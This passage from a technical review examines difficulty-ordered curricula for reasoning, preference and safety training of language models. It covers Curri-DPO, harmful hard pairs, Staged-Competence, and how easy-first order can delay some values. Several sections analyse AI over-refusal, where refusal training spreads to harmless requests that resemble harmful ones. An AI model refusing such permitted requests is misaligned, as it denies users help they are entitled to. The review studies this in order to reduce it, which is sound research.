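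A model can also have little left to learn from easy examples. In *Difficulty Is Not Enough*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026) sorted data by perplexity. In continued pretraining on mathematical text, training in sorted order gave an average score of 32.32 on three mathematics tests, compared with 31.68 for random order. But when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on worked mathematics solutions, sorted order gave an average of 52.8 over seven tests, compared with 53.8 for random order.

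The second result combines two opposite effects. Sorting lowered the average on the three mathematics tests from 42.3 to 38.1 but raised the average on the four general tests from 62.4 to 63.8, so the model learned less mathematics but kept more of its earlier skills. The size of the mathematics loss is uncertain because two of those tests have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either raises its score by 3.3 points.

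Jiang and colleagues propose dividing an example's difficulty by its utility, which IRT does not measure. They estimate utility from how far the example would move the training data towards the validation data. Strict sorting made batches less varied, so they instead draw examples at random from a window that gradually expands over the sorted list. With both changes, the fine-tuning average rose to 55.2.

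### Curricula in reinforcement learning

Difficulty matters more directly in reinforcement learning, because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt whose sampled answers all pass or all fail. The experiments here measure difficulty by the pass rate of the model being trained rather than by the responses of a crowd of models. They can still show whether training on easy prompts first helps, and how soon that order becomes outdated.

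In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with GRPO, using three random seeds. One curriculum ran from easy to hard in a fixed order, which they set before training using 32 attempts at each prompt. Two other curricula measured difficulty again during training and used a prompt only if the number of passes in eight attempts fell within a chosen band. One of these kept the band at medium difficulty, while the other moved it towards harder prompts whenever progress stalled.

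| Training | Prompts used | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | All, no difficulty ordering | 64.4% |
| Fixed easy-first order | All, ranked before training | 65.2% |
| Medium band throughout | 3 to 5 passes out of 8 | 64.5% |
| Staged, up to moderately hard | Ending with 2 to 4 passes out of 8 | 65.9% |
| Staged, then pushed harder | Ending with 1 to 3 passes out of 8 | 64.1% |

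The fixed order beat standard training by about 0.8 points with every seed, or roughly ten of the 1,319 test questions. The staged curriculum beat the fixed order by 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 points for the three seeds, so most of its lead comes from one run. For the first three rows, Li and colleagues report the best test accuracy at any point in training, which inflates those methods' scores, but they used separate problems to choose the staged model's stopping point.

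Training on the medium band did no better than standard training, even though its prompts have the highest reward variance and so should have given the strongest learning signal. The best results came after training on prompts that the model passed at most half the time. PUDF's rule, which admits only items with a pass probability of at least one half, would hold back most of those prompts. Selecting prompts by reward variance and matching them to the model's ability may both favor prompts that are too easy for reinforcement learning on mathematics.

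Training on the hardest band, however, lowered accuracy with all three seeds. Kordi and colleagues cite a seemingly conflicting 2025 study by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, in which training on the hardest examples with GRPO gave the best results. In both studies, which examples count as hardest depends on the model and the dataset, so the two may not have trained on comparable prompts.

Li and colleagues also tracked 1,495 problems through a standard run. The difficulty rankings at the start and end correlated at 0.81, but only 56 of the 270 problems that began in the medium band finished in it. This supports a fixed IRT order, which needs only the ranking to last, but most of a fixed selection of medium items would no longer be medium by the end. Many problems left the band because they became easier as the model improved. An IRT schedule with an updated $\theta$ could account for that change, but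 not for changes in how the problems ranked against one another.

Some of the apparent instability is sampling noise. Li and colleagues found that 53% of problems reversed direction at least once when they counted only pass-rate changes of 0.125 or more, but 5% did when they counted only changes of 0.25 or more. For a problem with a true pass rate of one half, 0.125 is one standard error of the difference between two estimates, each from 32 attempts.

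Ranking the prompts beforehand took about 239,000 answers, four times as many as a single GRPO pass over the data uses with eight answers per prompt. Having a crowd of 100 models answer each prompt once would take about 747,000. For a gain of 0.8 points, either ranking is worthwhile only if the builder can reuse it or has no other good use for the compute.

Other methods avoid strict sorting. *GanitLLM* (2026), which applies GRPO to Bengali mathematics, warns that sorting a whole dataset from easy to hard can make the model overfit to simple problems early on. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the E2H Reasoner as breaking complex problems into progressively harder tasks and scheduling them probabilistically. Both methods allow some variety at each stage, much like Jiang and colleagues' expanding window.

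### From reasoning tasks to alignment data

Curricula have helped most often when data are noisy and limited, as alignment data tend to be, so the null results on clean data are weaker evidence against using them here. But if curricula help by postponing bad labels, a builder could get the same benefit more directly by removing those labels. Comparing IRT order with random order on a safety dataset, before and after filtering out bad labels, would help test this explanation. If the advantage of IRT order disappeared after filtering, it probably came from postponing bad labels.

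The training methods carry over less well to alignment. PUDF fine-tuned classifiers for up to 20 epochs, far longer than most alignment runs. None of these experiments used DPO, which already reduces the weight of preference pairs that the model being trained ranks correctly. An easy-first order would therefore start with pairs that soon contribute little to training, so it could have a smaller effect than in ordinary fine-tuning.

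The biggest difference is in what counts as improvement. On GSM8K, a model that solves more problems is better, so accuracy is enough to measure improvement. A total score on safety data can hide a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it could also hide an effect of the order. Kordi and colleagues found that performance fell at difficulties far from the training difficulty, and training on one kind of alignment example could similarly damage behaviour on another kind, even one of equal difficulty. General skills are also worth testing, because Jiang and colleagues found that the order can change how much a model forgets.

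IRT parameters can be updated during alignment training. Yazdani and colleagues predict each rubric criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, then refine the estimates with new verdicts as the trainee changes. They use IRT to set rewards rather than to order prompts, but an IRT curriculum could update its difficulties in a similar way.

An alignment experiment could directly reuse Inamdar and colleagues' comparisons by training on the same items in easy-first, hard-first and random order, and adding a run on the unfiltered data. It would need large test sets, because most of the gains above are around one point. If two models each behave correctly about 90% of the time, detecting a one-point difference at two standard errors takes roughly 7,200 test prompts, or fewer if they fail on the same prompts. HarmBench had 296 usable items in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' calibration,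 so one point there is about three prompts.

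## Difficulty-ordered preference and safety training

Since 2024, researchers have trained models on preference pairs in order of difficulty, using scores from a rater, a reward model or the model being trained instead of a crowd. These experiments are still closer to the IRT proposal than the reasoning experiments are, because they use DPO and evaluate the model's behavior. But most of them change the reference model or the mix of pairs along with the order, so the effect of the order is hard to isolate.

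### Curri-DPO and later preference curricula

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues introduced Curri-DPO in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (2024). They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 has rated four responses to each prompt. They paired the best response to each prompt with each of the other three and trained in three stages. The first stage used the pairs with the worst response, where the rating gap is widest, and the last used the pairs with the second-best response. After each stage, the trained model became the reference model for the next.

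Under a fixed reference, DPO gives little weight to a pair once the trainee has separated its two responses. Replacing the reference with the trained model resets $h$ to 0 for every response, so every pair again gets the initial gradient factor of 0.5. The penalty for drifting is also measured from the new model, so over three stages the trainee can move much further from where it began.

Pattnaik and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B and human ratings. The table shows results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, and on WizardLM, a set of 218 questions on which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those it gave before preference training.

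| Training | Zephyr 7B, MT-Bench | Zephyr 7B, WizardLM win rate | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B, WizardLM win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest-gap pairs only | 7.08 | 83.4% | 5.32 | 69.5% |
| All three pairs, shuffled | 6.91 | 74.7% | 5.44 | 65.2% |
| Easy-first stages, fixed reference | 6.94 | 81.6% | 5.36 | 68.0% |
| Easy-first stages, updated reference | 7.43 | 87.1% | 5.71 | 81.8% |

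With a fixed reference, easy-first stages barely changed the MT-Bench score compared with shuffling, but raised the WizardLM win rate by 6.9 and 2.8 points. Updating the reference between stages then added 0.49 and 0.35 points to the MT-Bench score, and 5.5 and 13.8 points to the WizardLM win rate. So the updates seem to matter more than the order. However, Pattnaik and colleagues didn't try updating the reference between stages of shuffled pairs, which might have worked just as well. And when they ranked Zephyr's pairs by the reference model's log-probabilities instead of GPT-4's ratings, updating the reference lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.36 to 7.01, although the WizardLM win rate still rose.

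They also ran a hard-first control, which is better evidence about the effect of order. A 13-billion-parameter model trained easy-first scored 7.05 on MT-Bench and won 76.1% of WizardLM comparisons. Trained hard-first, it scored 6.98 and won 70.6%, slightly worse than with ordinary DPO on the widest-gap pairs (7.00 and 71.7%). The WizardLM difference between the two orders is about 12 of the 218 questions.

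*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) also tests the effect of order alone. Its method uses reinforcement learning to satisfy users with diverse preferences, working through a sequence of other users before reaching those who are hard to satisfy. Running the same intermediate stages in random order, with the same training budget for each, gave uniformly worse results. This shows that order can matter in preference training, but the method orders whole reward models, one per user, rather than examples.

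Other versions measure difficulty differently. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) ranks generated images with a reward model and starts with pairs far apart in the ranking. *STAGE* (2026) adapts Curri-DPO by pairing a response from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a smaller model, which has 0.6 billion parameters in the first stage, 8 billion in the second and 30 billion in the third. Of these methods, STAGE comes closest to using a crowd of test-takers, but its models only write the responses. STAGE doesn't test them on the pairs, so it can't detect that one prompt is harder than another.

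Curri-DPO has the same limitation because it ranks pairs only within each prompt. A simple equation and Goldbach's conjecture can each produce a pair with a wide gap, and both would go into the first stage. The two-dimensional curriculum of April 2025 therefore scores the complexity of the prompt as well as the gap between the responses. An IRT difficulty would combine the two, since a crowd may get a pair wrong either because the prompt is complex or because the responses are close. But ranking within prompts has an advantage for alignment data, because every prompt appears in every stage and no topic is left until the end.

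### Pairs that are too hard

In the table above, shuffling in the two harder sets of pairs lowered the WizardLM win rate for both models compared with the widest-gap pairs alone. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) studied this effect directly and concluded that very difficult pairs harm alignment.

They first checked whether pairs have a stable difficulty at all. For each of 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the earliest training step after which

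$$\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] > 0.4$$

held for the rest of the run. Across 40 runs, with four models and ten training subsets each, the models learned the pairs in much the same order. This is encouraging for a crowd-based score, because it suggests that models of different families agree to a fair extent on which pairs are hard.

Checking every pair after every update takes too much computation for a whole dataset, so Gao and colleagues used validation loss instead. They split the data in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and computed the DPO loss on the other. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure with three random splits. The resulting ranking correlated with the learning order at 0.92 to 0.93.

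With this ranking, Gao and colleagues trained four models on two datasets in three ways: in random order, in easy-first order, and in random order on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs. Performance declined when the easy-first runs reached the hard pairs, which came last. On UltraFeedback, training on those pairs lowered the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4%. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so they attribute the benefit mainly to leaving out hard pairs.

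Wrong labels could explain why difficult pairs harm training, so Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't help. But that test would miss a large amount of label noise, because if 20% of those pairs had wrong labels, reversing all of them would leave 80% wrong. A more selective test reversed only the labels that a reward model flagged as wrong. This raised the win rate from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral 7B and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama 3 8B, whereas training on the easiest half of the data gave 28.9% and 25.3%. Unless the reward model missed most of the errors, wrong labels explain only a small part of the harm.

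Gao and colleagues explain this by arguing that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. On one dataset, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse with a ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own. So an IRT order derived from other models could work reasonably well, but when to stop training would still depend on the model being trained.

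*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* argued in response, in February 2026, that hard pairs are useful when trained with a different loss. Its method applies DPO to pairs in order from largest to smallest rating margin, then switches to supervised fine-tuning for pairs with margins below 0.5, which avoids likelihood displacement. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 open-ended questions, Llama 3 8B reached a win rate of 36.7% with this method, compared with 30.4% with Gao and colleagues' method and 16.8% with ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended questions, the new method scored lower than ordinary DPO, at 16.6% compared with 20.4%.

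The result depends heavily on where the switch happens. Setting the cut-off at a margin of 1.5 sent about half of the pairs to supervised fine-tuning, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 2.6%, from 10.2% before any preference training. Discarding hard pairs isn't safe either. When the paper applied Gao and colleagues' method to an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the model won 1.1% of comparisons, compared with 20.3% after ordinary DPO.

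Both papers found that DPO on the hardest pairs can do harm. Their results differ on whether ordering the pairs helps, since *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found that sorting helped even when DPO eventually trained on every pair. Their different difficulty measures may explain some of this disagreement. Both test general helpfulness, where longer answers tend to win, so neither shows how hard pairs affect refusals.

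### A curriculum for safety data

Kumar and colleagues applied these ideas to safety with a method called Staged-Competence. Before training, the trainee writes a response $\hat y$ to the prompt of each pair. A small text encoder turns $\hat y$, the safe response $y_w$ and the unsafe response $y_l$ into vectors $e(\cdot)$, and the margin is the difference between two cosine similarities:

$$m = \cos\big(e(\hat y), e(y_w)\big) - \cos\big(e(\hat y), e(y_l)\big).$$

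If the trainee's response has similarity 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair counts as fairly easy. If the similarities are reversed, the margin is −0.3 and the pair counts as hard. The margin puts all pairs in the dataset on one list, unlike Curri-DPO's ranking.

Training then proceeds in three steps:

1. Sort the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest and cut the list into three equal buckets.
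2. Train with DPO on the easiest bucket. At first only its easiest 1% is available, and the pool grows by the square-root schedule until it covers the whole bucket at the end of the stage.
3. Make the trained model the new reference model, and repeat with the next bucket.

Kumar and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose safety guardrails had been removed. Each model trained on about 7,400 pairs that had passed a filter for label errors. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, and ran every method with three random seeds. They tested the models on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, three sets of harmful requests that differ from the training prompts.

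Before training, the models gave harmful responses to 73% to 94% of these requests, depending on the model and benchmark. The average was 23.5% after standard DPO in random order and 9.9% after Staged-Competence. Averaged over five ways of attacking the models' safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. The true rates are probably somewhat higher for every method, because 13 of the automated judge's 14 errors in a check against human annotators were harmful responses marked safe.

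The curriculum had much less effect on held-out preference pairs, raising the share that models ranked correctly by only 1.1 to 2.7 points over standard DPO. On two of the three models, training with Curri-DPO led to more correct rankings than Staged-Competence, but models trained with it gave harmful responses about twice as often overall. An experiment with IRT difficulty therefore needs to test what models write, because ranking accuracy could easily miss the effect.

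The margin may not measure difficulty well. A model without guardrails usually complies, so $\hat y$ is usually an attempt to help. A safe response that discusses the topic at length may resemble that attempt more than a one-line refusal does, only because it shares more words. The margin could then place detailed safe answers early and blunt refusals late, regardless of which are harder for the model to learn. The margin also depends on a single sampled response, which adds noise.

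### Which part of the method helps

Kumar and colleagues also tested simpler methods. One used a fixed easy-first order with a single reference model. Another was a version of Curri-DPO, with three buckets and updated references but random order within each bucket. A third used one growing pool over all the data, with no reference updates. Averaging over the three benchmarks gives these harmful response rates:

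| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Average | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% | |
| Fixed easy-first order | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% | 4.2 |
| Reference updates, shuffled buckets | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% | 4.5 |
| Growing pool | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% | 9.7 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% | 13.6 |

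The fixed order is the closest match to a plain IRT curriculum, and its gain of about 4.2 points is the best available estimate of how much easy-first order alone improves safety. The gain is modest, but all three models improved.

The growing pool looks more than twice as effective mostly because of the Qwen results. On Llama and Yi alone, the three simpler methods reduce harmful responses by nearly the same amount (4.5, 4.7 and 4.8 points). Standard DPO was also unstable on Qwen, where its harmful response rate on AdvBench was 45.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points between seeds.

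None of the three isolates a single cause. The version with reference updates still moves from easy buckets to hard ones, so its gain could come from the updates, the coarse order or both. The growing pool changes how often the trainee sees each pair. Let $d$ be a pair's relative rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and $u$ the fraction of training completed. The pool covers roughly the easiest $\sqrt{u}$ of the data, so a pair becomes available at $u = d^2$. If every batch is a random draw from the pool, then over $E$ epochs' worth of steps the pair comes up on average

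$$E\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{du}{\sqrt{u}} = 2E(1-d)$$

times. With the five epochs that Kumar and colleagues used, the easiest pair comes up about ten times, a middling one five times and one at the 90th percentile only once. About a tenth of all pairs never come up at all. The fixed order uses every pair five times.

Given Gao and colleagues' results, the growing pool may help mainly because it nearly leaves out the hardest pairs. Staged-Competence complicates this explanation because its pool starts over in each difficulty bucket. The model sees the easiest pairs of the hardest third about ten times and the hardest pairs of the easiest third hardly ever, so it still trains often on fairly hard pairs, though not on the very hardest.

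Reference updates might also work by letting the trainee change more. Suppose that with $\beta = 0.1$ each stage widens the gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe responses by 20, for a total of 60 after three stages. Under a single fixed reference, a gap that large would reduce the gradient factor to about 0.002, so standard DPO would have almost stopped changing the model long before reaching it. Kumar and colleagues found that Staged-Competence separated the responses in held-out pairs about 2.5 times as widely as standard DPO. It also suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response. They interpret this as deeper alignment, but suppression grew by a similar factor throughout the response, which a larger overall change would also produce. Testing standard DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would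 help distinguish the two explanations.

### Side effects and kinds of harm

The gain in safety came with a small loss of general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic questions, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points compared with standard DPO. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense reasoning, fell by 3.2 points on Llama and rose slightly on the other two models.

Over-refusal stayed near zero on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. It rose from 0.1% to 0.3% on Llama, stayed at 0.0% on Qwen and fell from 1.6% to 1.1% on Yi. This is reassuring about the method as Kumar and colleagues used it, but it is little evidence of how the method handles conflicts between values, because their filter kept only pairs with a safe better response and an unsafe worse one. The data therefore had no pairs in which the worse response was an unnecessary refusal. They report over-refusal only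 for standard DPO and the full method.

Kumar and colleagues sorted the training and test prompts by kind of harm. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the test prompts.

| Category | Share of training prompts | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
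| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| All categories under 5% | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All other categories | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Harmful responses fell by 22.2 points in the rare categories and 12.1 points in the others. Kumar and colleagues stress that the gain is largest where training coverage is thinnest, but the relative reductions are almost the same, at 75% and 73%. The absolute drop was larger in the rare categories because standard DPO left more harmful responses there. The results show that the gain extends to kinds of harm with few training examples, but not that the curriculum is especially good at generalising to them.

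The breakdown covers only standard DPO and Staged-Competence, so it can't show whether the order, the reference updates or the growing pool helped with any particular kind of harm.

The overall benefit varies a lot with the setting. In single runs on Qwen3 models, the advantage over standard DPO grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. On a different dataset of 45,175 pairs, Staged-Competence cut the harmful response rate from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen, but only from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama. When the models kept their original guardrails, standard DPO already left few harmful responses, and the largest improvement was 2.9 points, for Llama on SORRY-Bench. A developer starting from an ordinary chat model should expect gains of that size.

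### The missing controls

Kumar and colleagues did not test a hard-first order or random difficulty ranks, so we can't tell how much of the 13.6-point reduction depends on difficulty. With random ranks, the model would still get two reference updates and would still train on some pairs ten times and on others hardly at all. If that worked as well, the margin would be irrelevant, and replacing it with an IRT score wouldn't help.

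A hard-first run would test whether the direction of the ordering matters. Pattnaik and colleagues got worse results when they reversed their stages, but results on reasoning tasks are mixed. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), easy-first order beat random order and hard-first order did worst. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that easy-first training helped more on hard problems and hard-first training helped more on easy ones, but neither matched uniform mixing overall. A model may end up best at what it trained on last. On safety data, an average over all harmful requests would hide a shift in performance between easy and hard ones.

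### Replacing the margin with an IRT score

The algorithm uses the margin $m$ only to rank the pairs, so another difficulty measure can easily replace it. A crowd of models would compute the log-probabilities of both responses in each of the 7,400 training pairs, and a model would pass a pair if it gave the safe response the higher value. For 100 models, this takes about 1.5 million log-probability calculations, without generating text. The crowd should include models without guardrails so that even the easiest pairs have some failures. A Rasch fit would then give each pair a difficulty $b$. The algorithm would sort the pairs by ascending $b$ instead of descending $m$, with ties in random order, and the buckets, pool schedule and reference updates would stay the same.

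Because only the ranks matter and every model scores every pair, raw pass rates would work just as well as IRT. The experiment would therefore compare difficulty for a group of models with difficulty for the trainee itself. Testing what IRT adds beyond pass rates would require a second version, in which the trainee's estimated ability controls how the pool grows.

The most useful comparison keeps the pairs, the number of steps and the reference updates fixed and changes only the ranks or the timing:

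| Run to compare with the IRT order | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Ranks from Kumar and colleagues' margin | Whether a crowd orders the pairs better than the trainee's own responses do |
| Random ranks | Whether difficulty matters at all |
| Reversed IRT ranks | Whether easy pairs should come first |
| Each pair as often as in the IRT run, at random times | Whether the order matters beyond how often pairs repeat |

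Three seeds would probably be too few. On Qwen, the harmful response rates under Staged-Competence had standard deviations of 3.3 to 4.2 points across seeds. With a standard deviation of 3.5 points, detecting a 4-point difference on one benchmark at two standard errors takes about six seeds per condition. Kumar and colleagues' 45 main runs took 450 to 600 hours on a single GPU, or 10 to 13 hours each. Running all five conditions with six seeds on one model would therefore take roughly 300 to 400 hours, plus the time to score the pairs with the crowd.

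## Which values an easy-first order presents first

In Kumar and colleagues' filtered data, the better response in every pair was the safe one, so their curriculum could change only how early the model trained on each kind of harmful request. Most alignment datasets, however, mix several values. If items for one value tend to be easier than items for another, sorting by difficulty also partly sorts the data by value.

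### An invented dataset with three values

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 plainly harmful requests that the trainee should refuse, 1,000 questions that test truthfulness, and 1,000 harmless lookalikes that it should answer. Within each group, the crowd's difficulties follow a normal distribution. The harmful requests average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.7, the truthfulness questions average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the lookalikes average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.7. A builder sorts all 3,000 items by difficulty $b$, easiest first, and trains on them in three stages.

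| Stage | Difficulty | Harmful requests | Truthfulness | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | Below −0.60 | 715 | 274 | 11 |
| Middle third | −0.60 to 0.60 | 274 | 453 | 274 |
| Hardest third | Above 0.60 | 11 | 274 | 715 |

The middle row adds up to 1,001 because of rounding. The first 300 items would probably include no lookalikes. The size of the shift depends on how far apart the averages are. If they were −0.3, 0 and 0.3, the easiest third would contain 467 harmful requests, 360 truthfulness questions and 173 lookalikes.

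Some evidence suggests that plain harm is easy for current models. Stewart and colleagues report average pass rates of 92% to 94% on three refusal datasets from the HELM Safety leaderboard, compared with 67% on HarmBench. If every model has ability 0, an item that 93% of models pass has a Rasch difficulty of −2.6, and one that 67% pass has a difficulty of −0.7. But these models have all had safety training. Models without it would comply with nearly everything, so the lookalikes would be easy, the harmful requests would be hard, and the order in the table would be reversed.

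### What the easiest third would teach

The easiest third contains 65 harmful requests for every harmless lookalike. A model trained only on that third could in principle learn to refuse only harmful requests, but training a model to refuse some prompts tends to make it refuse similar ones too.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusal rates on harmless prompts that resembled them also rose above 20%. Harmful requests made up less than 5% of that training data, compared with 72% of the easiest third above.

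Their explanation is that training a model to give response $y$ to prompt $x$ also changes the probability of $y$ on another prompt $x'$, roughly in proportion to a similarity $K(x', x)$, which measures how similarly the two prompts' outputs depend on the model's weights. This similarity was high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes and stayed roughly constant throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning did little to teach the model to tell them apart. The effect also appeared early, with the probability of refusing a request to describe how a hurricane forms reaching about 10% in the first half of one run.

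Correct labels don't prevent this. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define a model's leaning towards refusal on a lookalike $x$ as

$$m = \log\pi(\text{refusal}\mid x) - \log\pi(\text{helpful answer}\mid x).$$

Let $g_r$ and $g_h$ be the loss gradients for refusing and for answering the lookalike, and $\bar g$ the average gradient from harmful requests. A small training step on the harmful requests, with learning rate $\eta$, changes $m$ by about

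$$\eta\,\langle g_r - g_h,\; \bar g\rangle.$$

So $m$ rises whenever the harmful requests' gradient is more closely aligned with refusing the lookalike than with answering it. Chen and colleagues found this closer alignment with refusal on Llama 2 7B. Lookalikes in the training data lower $m$. If one lookalike lowers $m$ as much as one harmful request raises it, the two effects cancel out in a shuffled version of the invented dataset. In the easiest third, each lookalike's effect would have to be 65 times as large as each harmful request's for them to cancel out.

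Two other papers describe the same problem. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to models learning to associate refusal with harmless cues that appear in harmful prompts. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that after ordinary safety fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B fully complied with only 24.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 56.8%, although both had high compliance beforehand.

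These results all come from supervised fine-tuning, and preference training may push models towards refusal less strongly. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on one of its models, describes preference tuning as crucial for limiting over-refusal but less efficient than supervised fine-tuning at making the model safer. Over-refusal also stayed near zero in Kumar and colleagues' DPO runs, even though their data contained no examples of unnecessary refusal.

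How DPO on one value affects another depends on the dataset. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one value at a time and tested it on both values in each dataset. They counted the held-out pairs on which training had strengthened the model's preference for the better response, so 50% is the neutral baseline. After the first stage the results were:

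| Dataset | Trained on | Score on that value | Score on the other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0% | 38.1% (helpfulness) |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1% | 41.1% (harmlessness) |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1% | 51.2% (coherence) |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0% | 45.3% (verbosity) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6% | 51.4% (helpfulness) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3% | 73.5% (harmlessness) |

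On HH-RLHF, improving either helpfulness or harmlessness damaged the other, although the two subsets share less than 1% of their prompts and contain no pairs with opposite labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, training on helpfulness also improved harmlessness. A first stage dominated by one value could therefore harm the others, leave them unchanged or improve them, and item difficulties alone can't predict which.

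### Why some values count as easy

Plainly harmful requests are easy items for the crowd because developers have trained current models to refuse them. A value that few developers train for will look hard, even if a model could learn it quickly.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how narrow the models' shared values are in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses to everyday prompts, then compared those choices with the answers of 21 language models. Within each country, people's values varied widely, from traditional to secular and from security-focused to self-expressive. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

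One of their examples is a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. Suppose 85% of a crowd prefers the secular reply and every model has ability 0. The pair's difficulty is then −1.73 if the annotator chose the secular reply and +1.73 if the annotator chose the religious one. The texts are the same in both cases and neither label is a mistake, but an easy-first order would present the secular judgement near the start and the religious one near the end.

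Such values can have high difficulty without being hard to teach. *PLURAL* (2026) turned survey answers from 20 countries into about 500,000 preference examples. Training on these examples brought models closer to the target countries' values, with up to 27.7% lower average error than strong baselines.

The crowd's training data also affect which answers are easy for it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two popular instruction datasets. In WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, 72.3% of the sampled responses on contested topics were neutral. In Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, 67% supported the position in question. The models moved towards the typical stance of the dataset they were trained on. Neutral answers would therefore probably be easy for a crowd fine-tuned on WildChat, and agreement would be easy for one fine-tuned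 on Alpaca.

Adding models with more preference training probably wouldn't balance the crowd. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested DPO and GRPO with preferences from both humans and an AI, and found no systematic improvement in how evenly the models represented different countries.

A late position isn't always unfair to a value. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, distinguishes whose preferences the data represent from whether those preferences are worth perpetuating. Most models may fail an item because it rewards a prejudice that developers have trained out of them. That item can have the same $b$ as one that reflects a neglected religious outlook, so someone has to read the items to tell them apart.

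### Values held back by an ability threshold

Sorting only delays the harder values, but Lalor and Yu's rule, which trains on items with $b \le \theta$, can leave them out. In the invented dataset, the rule admits these items:

| Trainee's ability θ | Harmful requests | Truthfulness | Lookalikes | Lookalikes' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 500 | 159 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 923 | 500 | 77 | 5% |
| 1 | 998 | 841 | 500 | 21% |
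| 2 | 1,000 | 977 | 923 | 32% |

A single ability estimate can hide a complete failure on one value. Suppose the trainee correctly handles every harmful request, half of the truthfulness questions and none of the lookalikes. It has passed half of the items overall, so its Rasch ability is 0 and it gets only 77 lookalikes, mixed with 923 requests to refuse. If it then masters truthfulness, its ability rises to about 0.9 and it gets about 430 lookalikes. The trainee therefore has to do very well on the other two values before it sees even half of the examples for the one it is failing.

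The rule can also remove lookalikes again if learning to answer them makes the trainee fail on some harmful requests, which lowers its estimated ability.

The remaining lookalikes enter training only if the run is long enough, and an alignment run of one or two epochs may end long before $\theta$ reaches 2. Even PUDF's longer runs did best on two tasks before the hardest 5% to 10% of the data had entered training, which *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* presents as an advantage. In the invented dataset, however, the hardest tenth consists of about 234 lookalikes, 66 truthfulness questions and no harmful requests. Stopping before this tenth enters training would leave out nearly a quarter of the lookalikes, all of them correctly labelled.

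### Values dropped by discrimination

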